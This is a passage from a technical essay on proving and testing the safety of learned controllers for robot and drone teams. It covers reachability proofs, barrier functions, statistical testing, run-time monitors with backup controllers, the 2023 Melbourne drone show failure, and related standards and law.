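The shape of the regions adds to the problem. A box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees is about 1.4 times as wide as the square, and eight such turns widen it 16-fold. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes this "wrapping effect" as a major source of error in early verifiers. (If the policy itself amplifies small differences, the true region grows too, and no better calculation can prevent it.)

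If a verifier's region touches a collision state, the verifier therefore returns "inconclusive", which doesn't mean the controller is unsafe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce the growth of these regions by carrying linear bounds through the network, the dynamics and successive time steps together, and by splitting regions where the bounds are loose. They tested their program, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems, each with a single controlled system. Eight of the 12 specifications are true, and CLIPPER certified six of these. It took 0.5 seconds on a cruise-control problem and 79 seconds on a problem with a simple wheeled vehicle, which took an older solver four and a half hours.

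Verifying a learned controller for even one realistic drone is still difficult. None of the six programs in the comparison certified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, over a horizon of 50 steps. The proofs also cover only a discrete-time approximation of the motion, not what happens between steps.

### Working backwards from a collision

Forward regions work especially badly for collision avoidance, because a policy may pass an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A single convex region that contains both paths also contains the obstacle between them.

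Working backwards avoids this. The verifier starts from the set of collision states and looks for every state from which the policy leads into that set in one step. If all of these are already collision states, no run that starts outside the set can enter it, however long it lasts. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) certified a simplified ground robot this way in a case where the forward method failed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

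*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) extended the backward method to two moving robots by working with their relative position. For each of several directions, an optimisation program finds the furthest relative position from which the two policies could still cause a collision at the next step. The calculation allows for bounded measurement errors but assumes the dynamics are known and linear.

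Verification took 11 seconds for two networks that imitate a hand-made avoidance rule, with position errors of up to the robots' radius. The pair did not pass, because collisions could not be ruled out for one range of relative positions. Dong and colleagues write that the method identified unsafe cases that two million sampled runs had missed. Some of these may be false alarms, since the computed region is deliberately too large.

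Robots with momentum can hardly pass this test, because two robots approaching each other fast from just outside the minimum distance will get too close under any policy. A proof for such robots has to start from a safe set that accounts for speed, such as one defined by a barrier function.

### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

To verify a learned barrier, a program must show that $h$ is negative in every unsafe state and that the barrier condition holds wherever $h\ge0$. Only one step needs checking, so there is no growing region of reachable states to track, and the result holds for runs of any length. But the proof must cover the entire safe set instead of a small starting region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) calls this check the main computational bottleneck of learned barriers and reports that network size and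 the number of state variables limit it.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) builds verification into training. Each robot has its own barrier $h_i$, which depends on its state and those of its nearest neighbours. After each round of training, a neural network verifier searches for states that violate the conditions. The program adds each violation to the training data, along with 20 slightly altered copies, and trains again until the verifier finds none.

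Their condition includes a margin $m_i$ for model error:

$$\frac{h_i(\hat x_{k+1})-h_i(x_k)}{T}\ \ge\ \sum_j\mu_{ij}h_j(x_k)+m_i,\qquad m_i=\tfrac12T(L_hL_x+L_{\dot h})M_x+L_h\hat\varepsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the step length, and $\hat x_{k+1}$ is the predicted next state. The weights $\mu_{ij}$ set how much a neighbour's safety margin counts. The constants $L_h$, $L_{\dot h}$ and $L_x$ limit how steeply the barrier, its rate of change and the motion can vary, $M_x$ is the maximum speed of the motion, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the largest model error. With $T=0.05$ s, $L_h=M_x=1$, $L_x=L_{\dot h}=2$ and $\hat\varepsilon=0.05$, the margin is $0.10+0.05=0.15$ per second. The first term covers the error from treating continuous motion as discrete steps, and the second covers model error.

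The value of $\hat\varepsilon$ is less reliable than the rest. Zhou and colleagues take the largest error at the points of a grid, and the error may be larger between them. They also measure the error against equations known in advance, which their networks approximate, so $\hat\varepsilon$ doesn't include the difference between those equations and a real vehicle with worn brakes. An engineer could use a bound from real drives instead, but the condition would then be harder to satisfy. The condition also has no term for measurement error, and Zhou and colleagues leave delays to future work.

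### Why teams are harder

Garg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no one had yet applied neural network verifiers to multi-robot systems. They put the practical limit for verification at a few hundred neurons and noted that existing verifiers could not handle graph neural networks. Even the best verifiers fail on a single quadrotor with 12 state variables, and a team of eight has 96.

A team's structure also changes during a run. A robot in a team of ten may have anywhere from zero to nine neighbours, and a proof for three neighbours does not cover the case of four. Messages arrive late as well. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports broadcast times of 300 to 500 ms, measured in outdoor flights with eight drones. In that time, a neighbour flying at 1 m/s can move up to half a metre from its reported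 position. A verifier must either widen the region where the neighbour could be by that distance or include the neighbour's past states as additional variables.

The first proofs for teams appeared in the same year as the survey, in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023). Gates and colleagues studied vehicles driving in a line, each controlled by a network with two layers of 15 neurons. Each vehicle reacts only to the one in front, so the verifier can calculate the region of states it could reach next from its own current region and that of the vehicle in front. For five vehicles, this took 20.8 seconds, compared with more than 11 hours when the verifier treated them as one system, and it gave the same bounds. The regions covered only five steps of 0.1 s, and they grew when the analysis allowed for a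 1% error in each vehicle's dynamics.

### Proofs for parts of a team

Compositional methods prove something about each robot and then combine the results. Each proof assumes something about the robot's neighbours, and these assumptions can be circular. Suppose engineers prove that robot A stays in its lane throughout a run if robot B does, and that B does if A does. Both statements would be true even if both robots left their lanes, so together they don't prove that either robot stays in its lane.

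Applying the assumption only to earlier steps solves this. If both robots start in their lanes, and each stays in its lane at the next step whenever both have stayed in theirs so far, then neither can ever leave. The method of Gates and colleagues has this form because each new region depends only on regions from the previous step.

The barriers of Zhou and colleagues avoid circularity in a similar way. The weights $\mu_{ij}$ for neighbours are never negative, so if $h_i$ falls to zero while every neighbour's barrier is still non-negative, the right-hand side of the condition is at least zero. This means $h_i$ can't fall further, so no robot can be the first to leave the safe set. The argument requires $h_i$ to change smoothly, which is a problem if neighbours come and go, but not for vehicles in a fixed line.

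In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), each of two agents must meet its specification with a certain probability, and each agent's guarantee is the other's assumption. The paper notes that the guarantees and assumptions are consistent. As the lane example shows, consistency would not be enough if each agent could meet its guarantee only because the other met its own.

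Dong and colleagues check every pair of robots separately. The pairwise barriers described earlier failed for three robots because each pair required a different evasive action from the robot in the middle. A backward proof covers the actions that the trained policies actually take, so if it holds for every possible position of the other robots, the proofs for all pairs together form a proof for the team. This condition is hard to meet in a crowd, where a third robot may push one of the pair towards the other.

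| Work | Team | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues | 5 vehicles in a line | 20.8 s | regions for five steps |
| Dong and colleagues | 2 robots | 11 s | possible collisions remain |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 robots, not trained to avoid each other | 322 s per pair | possible collisions remain |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 vehicles in a line | 2,223 s with training | verified |
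| Zhou and colleagues | 6 vehicles in a line | 7,207 s with training | verified |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 vehicles in a line | timed out | none |

Ten robots form 45 pairs, so checking every pair one after another would take about four hours, or a few minutes if enough computers ran the checks in parallel.

Zhou and colleagues also apply the controllers and barriers verified for three vehicles to lines of 30 and 300, with no extra computation. Their theorem doesn't seem to support this. It requires a one-to-one mapping from the robots of the new team into those of the verified team, which is impossible if the new team is larger. A condition that involves only a vehicle and the one in front may well carry over to longer lines, but that needs its own proof.

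#### Verifying a simpler copy

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, train a decision tree to copy each drone's policy, then verify the tree instead of the original network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of a collision on a grid of 20 × 20 cells. It does this for each pair of drones and adds the probabilities, which gives a valid upper limit for the whole team if the pairwise probabilities are correct.

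For seven drones, the sum over all 21 pairs was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% measured in simulation and below the chosen threshold of 1%. But the pairwise figures depend on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimate from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the worst-case error of this estimate at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for all 21. They state that the total stays well below 1%, but with this error it could reach about 2.1%.

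The trees also choose a different action from the networks in 2.1% of cases, or about four times per drone over a run of 200 steps. The proof applies to the trees, so only the simulations connect it to the networks that would fly the drones.

### What test runs can establish

Statistical testing needs no equations and works for networks of any size. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If they do all succeed, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. What remains is

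$$p\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/n}\ \approx\ \frac3n .$$

Completing 1,000 runs without a failure bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, and completing 96 bounds it at 3.1%. Bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. With five-minute flights, that is 28 years of continuous flying, or ten days in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

The runs must be independent tests of the same controller. DGPPO's 96 test runs per environment were split among three separately trained policies, so each policy had 32 runs, which would give an upper bound of 8.9% on its failure rate if none failed. Eight drones in one flight count as one run, because they share the same wind and react to each other. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to 0.47%. If the engineers then retrain the policy, they must start counting again, because the retrained policy is a new controller.

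#### Only for the tested distribution

The bound applies to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. If engineers know how deployment differs, they can sometimes adjust the bound. Suppose gusts occur in 1% of the test runs but in 20% of real flights, and nothing else changes. Gusty flights are then 20 times as common as in the tests, so the real failure rate is at most 20 times the failure rate under test conditions, and a bound of 0.3% becomes 6%. If the tests included no gusts, multiplying the bound by a factor cannot account for them.

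Most published controllers have not been tested outdoors. Phillips and colleagues reviewed 330 robotics papers on the control, verification or task management of swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% included one with more than three drones. A bound obtained in simulation applies to the simulator, including its errors.

Knowing where failures occur can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. If all failures happen in gusts, and gusts occur in one flight in 1,000, engineers can test in gusts only. About 3,000 such flights without a failure bound the failure rate in gusts at 0.1% and the overall rate at one in a million. The overall bound holds only if calm flights never fail, which the gusty flights do not test.

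### Searching for rare failures

An automated search looks for failures by scoring each simulated run, for example by the smallest value of $h$ during the run, and changing the starting positions, wind or sensor errors to lower the score. A simple search keeps the worst run so far and varies its conditions slightly. Another trains a second policy to choose the disturbances, much as Lin and colleagues did to mislead a member of their StarCraft team.

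The search space for a team is enormous. The starting positions and velocities of eight drones are 48 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take 281 trillion runs. Garg and colleagues say that tests for teams should also vary the number of robots and the links between them.

A failure found in this way is certain and repeatable, at least in the simulator. A single run that reaches an unsafe state refutes a claim of safety, and Akinwande and colleagues ran a random sampler on their 12 benchmark problems to expose false specifications. Engineers can also use failures as training data, as Zhou and colleagues do with the violations their verifier finds. But finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen in real flights, and neither does a successful attack on a policy's observations.

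A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose two robots pass each other with 30 cm to spare from nearly every starting position, but turn to the same side and collide if they meet within 1 mm of exactly head-on. All the nearby runs score 30 cm, so nothing guides the search towards the failure. If the sideways offset is uniformly random, up to 1 m in either direction, one run in 1,000 fails on average, and 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing the problem.

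More computation doesn't always help find failures. In the path-finding study described earlier, a ten-step attack missed harmful errors that a single-step attack had found. Some global search methods are guaranteed to find a failure eventually, as Garg and colleagues note, but only under certain assumptions and with no useful limit on how long it takes. Because a search chooses each run based on earlier ones, its runs are not independent samples of real flights. A thousand search runs without a failure therefore don't justify the 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate that a thousand failure-free random runs would.

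## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Proofs and tests cannot cover every condition a robot team will meet, so engineers often add a way to override the learned controller while the robots are moving. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines the learned controller with a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The backup may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough to verify. When the monitor detects that the learned controller could soon bring the robot into a state from which the backup cannot recover, the switch puts the backup in control.

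*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a predefined roll and pull-up. Simplex replaces the whole command at once, whereas a barrier-based filter changes it only as much as needed for safety.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

Because robots need room to stop, the backup controller has to take over in a recoverable state, one from which it can keep the robot safe from then on. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of the rule for switching to the backup the key challenge of the architecture.

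Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, derive the rule from a barrier function. Let $\eta$ be the time between two checks. The most that $h$ can fall before the next check is about

$$\lambda=\eta\,\big|\min_u \dot h(x,u)\big| ,$$

where the minimum covers the worst actions of all the robots involved. A robot switches to its backup if $h<\lambda$ and switches back if $h>m\lambda$, with $m$ greater than 1 so that control does not flicker between the two.

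In the braking example, with 1 m to spare and a closing speed of 1.3 m/s, $h$ is about 0.11 m/s. If both robots accelerated towards each other as hard as they could, $h$ would fall at about 1.92 m/s². With ten checks a second, $\lambda$ is 0.19 m/s and the backup takes over. Doubling the rate to twenty checks a second halves $\lambda$ to 0.096 m/s, so the learned controller keeps control. More frequent checks therefore let the learned controller keep control in more situations, without any change to the controller or the brakes.

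Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup controller in the original Simplex architecture never returned control after taking over. Their version returns control to the learned controller and also retrains it after it has proposed an unsafe action.

In the distributed architecture, every robot has its own monitor, switch and backup, so some robots can fly on their learned policies while others use their backups. The backup raises the barrier values as fast as it can, with most weight on the neighbour closest to a violation. The two robots in each pair share responsibility for the pair's safety equally. The safety proof requires every robot in backup mode to choose a permitted action, but the row of three robots described earlier has states in which none exists. The proof also assumes that each robot knows its neighbours' positions and velocities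 exactly.

The backup also limits what the learned controller may do, since the robot must never leave the region from which the backup is certain to recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and computing their safe regions for the current situation during operation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when it used a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

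### Model predictive shielding

Computing all recoverable states in advance is infeasible for a large team. Model predictive shielding checks only the next state, by simulating the backup from there. One cycle has four steps:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the next state with the nominal model.
3. It simulates the backup from that state until the robots have stopped or a time limit runs out.
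4. If the robots stop without a collision, they carry out the learned action. Otherwise they carry out the backup's action.

Suppose the two robots in the braking example choose actions ten times a second, and their policies propose keeping a constant speed. After one step they would have 87 cm left in which to stop and would need 84.5 cm, so the shield allows the action. One step later, the same proposal would leave 74 cm, which is less than they need, so the shield rejects it and the robots brake. This is safe because the shield checked in the previous step that braking from this state would work. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a team that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

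#### Switching single robots

Applied to a whole team, this method makes every robot brake as soon as one is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead switches robots to the backup controller one group at a time. Its shield first simulates a step in which all robots use their learned policies. It then assigns the backup to each robot that could not recover after that step, and simulates the step again.

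The repetition is necessary because one robot's fallback can endanger another. In an example with three robots, the middle one is about to hit an obstacle, so the shield makes it brake. The robot on the right would then hit the middle one, so the shield makes it brake too. The robot on the left keeps using its learned policy. Trying every combination would take 1,024 simulations for ten robots, whereas this search needs at most about one per robot. If the search gets stuck, all robots use the backup, which the previous check showed to be safe.

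The experiments used three or four simulated robots with three or four obstacles. The backup braked as hard as possible, and the shield simulated up to three seconds, the time a robot needs to stop from top speed. With four robots and four obstacles, unshielded robots stayed safe less than half the time. With either shield, all robots stayed safe in all 500 episodes. Switching single robots to the backup often let them reach their goals about ten times as frequently as switching the whole team. With four robots, though, the shielded team reached far fewer goals than the unshielded one, probably because the robots often had to brake for each other.

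The perfect safety record follows from the theorem, since the shield used the simulator's own deterministic dynamics. With the weak batteries from the earlier example, the shield would still predict a stop within 84.5 cm, while the real robots would need 1.21 m. Simulating the backup with the weakest plausible brakes would correct this, but the shield would intervene earlier. The method also needs a central computer with access to every robot's state.

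#### Keeping the last safe plan

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to trust the backup controller. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's action. The monitor accepts the sequence only if, in its own simulation, the robots stay safe throughout the sequence and indefinitely after it. If the sequence fails this check, or the check takes too long, the robots continue with the last sequence that passed.

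The backup can therefore be a neural network. In simulations of F-16 aircraft, such networks caused collisions when they flew the aircraft directly. With the monitor, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern while keeping 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart. When there are disturbances, the monitor has to check every state the aircraft might reach, which again requires an accurate model.

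### Shields built from temporal logic

Some rules concern the order of events as well as distances. A warehouse might require that no robot enters a narrow corridor until the previous one has left it. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always", "until" and "eventually". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied shields built from these rules to learned policies.

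To build the shield, a program divides the robots' possible states into a finite number of cells and lists where each action could lead. It turns the rule into an automaton, a state machine that keeps track of the relevant past, such as whether the corridor is occupied. It then marks every combination of cell and automaton state that breaks the rule. It also marks every combination from which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more to mark. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked combination.

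The procedure needs a finite model, and the model must be coarse because its size grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a floor with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and eight have $10^{16}$. If the model also includes 25 possible velocities for each robot, even two robots have 6.25 million joint states.

Coarse cells make the shield more restrictive. With cells one metre wide, robots in adjacent cells could be almost touching or nearly two metres apart. To guarantee a separation of 50 cm, the shield must keep an empty cell between them, which can leave them almost three metres apart. The model can allow for weak brakes by listing every cell in which a robot might stop, but the shield then blocks even more actions. The shield's guarantee fails if the real robot can reach a cell not on the list.

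One decentralised approach gives each region of the floor its own shield, which handles only the robots inside it. In a region of 25 cells with at most two robots, the pair has 625 joint positions. Neighbouring shields have to agree before a robot crosses a border, and if the next region is full the robot may have to wait there, which aircraft that cannot hover are unable to do. Another approach gives each robot its own shield, which relies on assumptions about what the other robots will do. This approach must avoid the circular reasoning described for compositional proofs.

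A shield of this kind enforces only what Garg and colleagues call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so robots that never move also satisfy them.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Simplex monitors and shields depend on a model and on reported positions. A second kind of monitor checks whether these can still be trusted.

The most direct check compares each robot's motion with its predicted motion. Suppose a drone measures its acceleration ten times a second with an error of standard deviation 0.3 m/s², and an unexpected wind accelerates it towards its neighbour at a constant 0.3 m/s². The table compares three alarm rules for a team of eight, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

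| Alarm if the unexplained acceleration exceeds | False alarms in the team | Average time to detect the wind on one drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s² in one reading | every 9 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.285 m/s² averaged over 1 s | every 1.5 min | 1.8 s |
| 0.38 m/s² averaged over 1 s | every 66 min | 5 s |

Averaging reduces both false alarms and detection delay, but after that, reducing false alarms further slows detection. Larger teams also have more false alarms because more robots can raise one.

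Even 1.8 s is too long in an encounter. The two robots in the braking example have 15.5 cm more than their stopping distance. At 1.3 m/s they cover that in 0.12 s, which must include detection, switching and the motors' response. Such a monitor is therefore useful mainly if it detects the change before the robots come close, or if the safe set already allows for the distance they travel during the delay. Some faults, such as weak brakes, remain mostly hidden until an emergency stop.

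Another check runs several networks trained on the same task and measures how much their outputs differ. The outputs tend to be similar on inputs like those in the training data, because the networks learned the same answers there, and may diverge on other inputs. But the networks can also all give the same wrong answer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies and variants of learned components remain vulnerable to correlated faults, and recommends combining different algorithms or sensors.

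Robots in a team can also check their measurements against each other. If robot A measures 1.5 m to robot B while B measures 1.3 m to A, at least one measurement is wrong. With independent errors of 5 cm each, the two would normally differ by around 7 cm, so a 20 cm difference is suspicious. Two robots cannot determine which measurement is wrong, but a third may be able to. This check misses a GPS error common to all the robots, which only a sensor that doesn't rely on GPS, such as a camera, can reveal.

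#### A monitor without an alarm

A drone show in Melbourne in July 2023 shows how much reaction time matters. The drones followed pre-programmed waypoints, not a learned policy, and had no sensors for avoiding each other. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) and found that the wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 m/s soon after launch and reached more than twice that limit in the show area. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the harbour.

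The ground software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and deviation from their planned positions, much like the prediction-error monitor above. It displayed this estimate but raised no alarm, and the pilots did not know the display existed.

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were reporting errors indicating they were out of position. The swarm automatically moved on towards the show area. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because no drones had been selected, and the second reached the swarm about 70 seconds after those first errors. Within another minute, the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 drones.

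One of the position warnings also had too high a threshold to prevent collisions. It appeared when a drone was more than 80 cm from its target, but the show brought drones to within about 1.5 m of each other. If that distance is between their centres, two of these 36 cm wide drones could touch after each drifted 57 cm toward the other.

### What a whole team can fall back to

Ground robots can usually stop, though a stopped robot becomes an obstacle for those behind it, as in the example with three robots. Drones can hover or land. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft fly in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene. This takes a lot of space. The air taxis discussed earlier have a turning radius of 570 m at their usual speed, so with a separation of 460 m, the centres of neighbouring circles at the same height have to be 1.6 km apart, unless the aircraft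 coordinate their positions on the circles.

A fallback that is safe for one robot may be dangerous when a whole team uses it at once. The Melbourne drones could return to their launch point automatically, but the ATSB found that ordering the whole swarm to do so would probably have caused many collisions. Landing straight down is not always safe either. That swarm took off in ten layers, and a single drone landing from the top layer would have to descend past the others.

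The fallback must also work under the fault that triggered it. In Melbourne, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position when the wind was already too strong for them to do so. Similarly, if a learned policy fails because GPS positions are wrong, a fallback that steers by the same positions will also fail.

A team therefore needs a joint fallback, with paths and landing places that stay compatible if many robots use them at once. *MAMPS* checks this for the current state by simulating all the backups together. Separate monitors do not check it if each one assumes that the other robots will carry on normally.

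The failure of a drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 is less informative so far. Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that 89 of the display's 1,000 drones fell, six of them onto boardwalks and a bridge. Mejias and Roberts (2026) write in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that people have blamed radio interference. The ATSB opened an investigation without naming a cause and expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. These accounts do not mention learned control or establish that the drones' fallbacks conflicted with one another.

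### Standards and law

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes an arrangement much like Simplex. It allows an aircraft to use a complex function, such as a neural network, that its developers cannot fully verify, provided that a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft within safe limits. The developers must assure these parts to the level that the risk requires. However, the standard covers the systems of an individual aircraft and gives no method for checking that a whole team can recover at once.

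The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the policies discussed here, for later. It does not address learned control of robot teams.

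The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply to ground robots from 20 January 2027. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An independent body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. A Simplex design may avoid this assessment if only the hand-written monitor and backup perform the safety function. The wording also leaves unclear whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving.

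The regulation has no specific rules for learned team policies. But its definition of machinery includes assemblies of machines that work towards the same end under common control, so a fleet of warehouse robots could count as a single machine. Its manufacturer would then have to assess the risks of the fleet as a whole.
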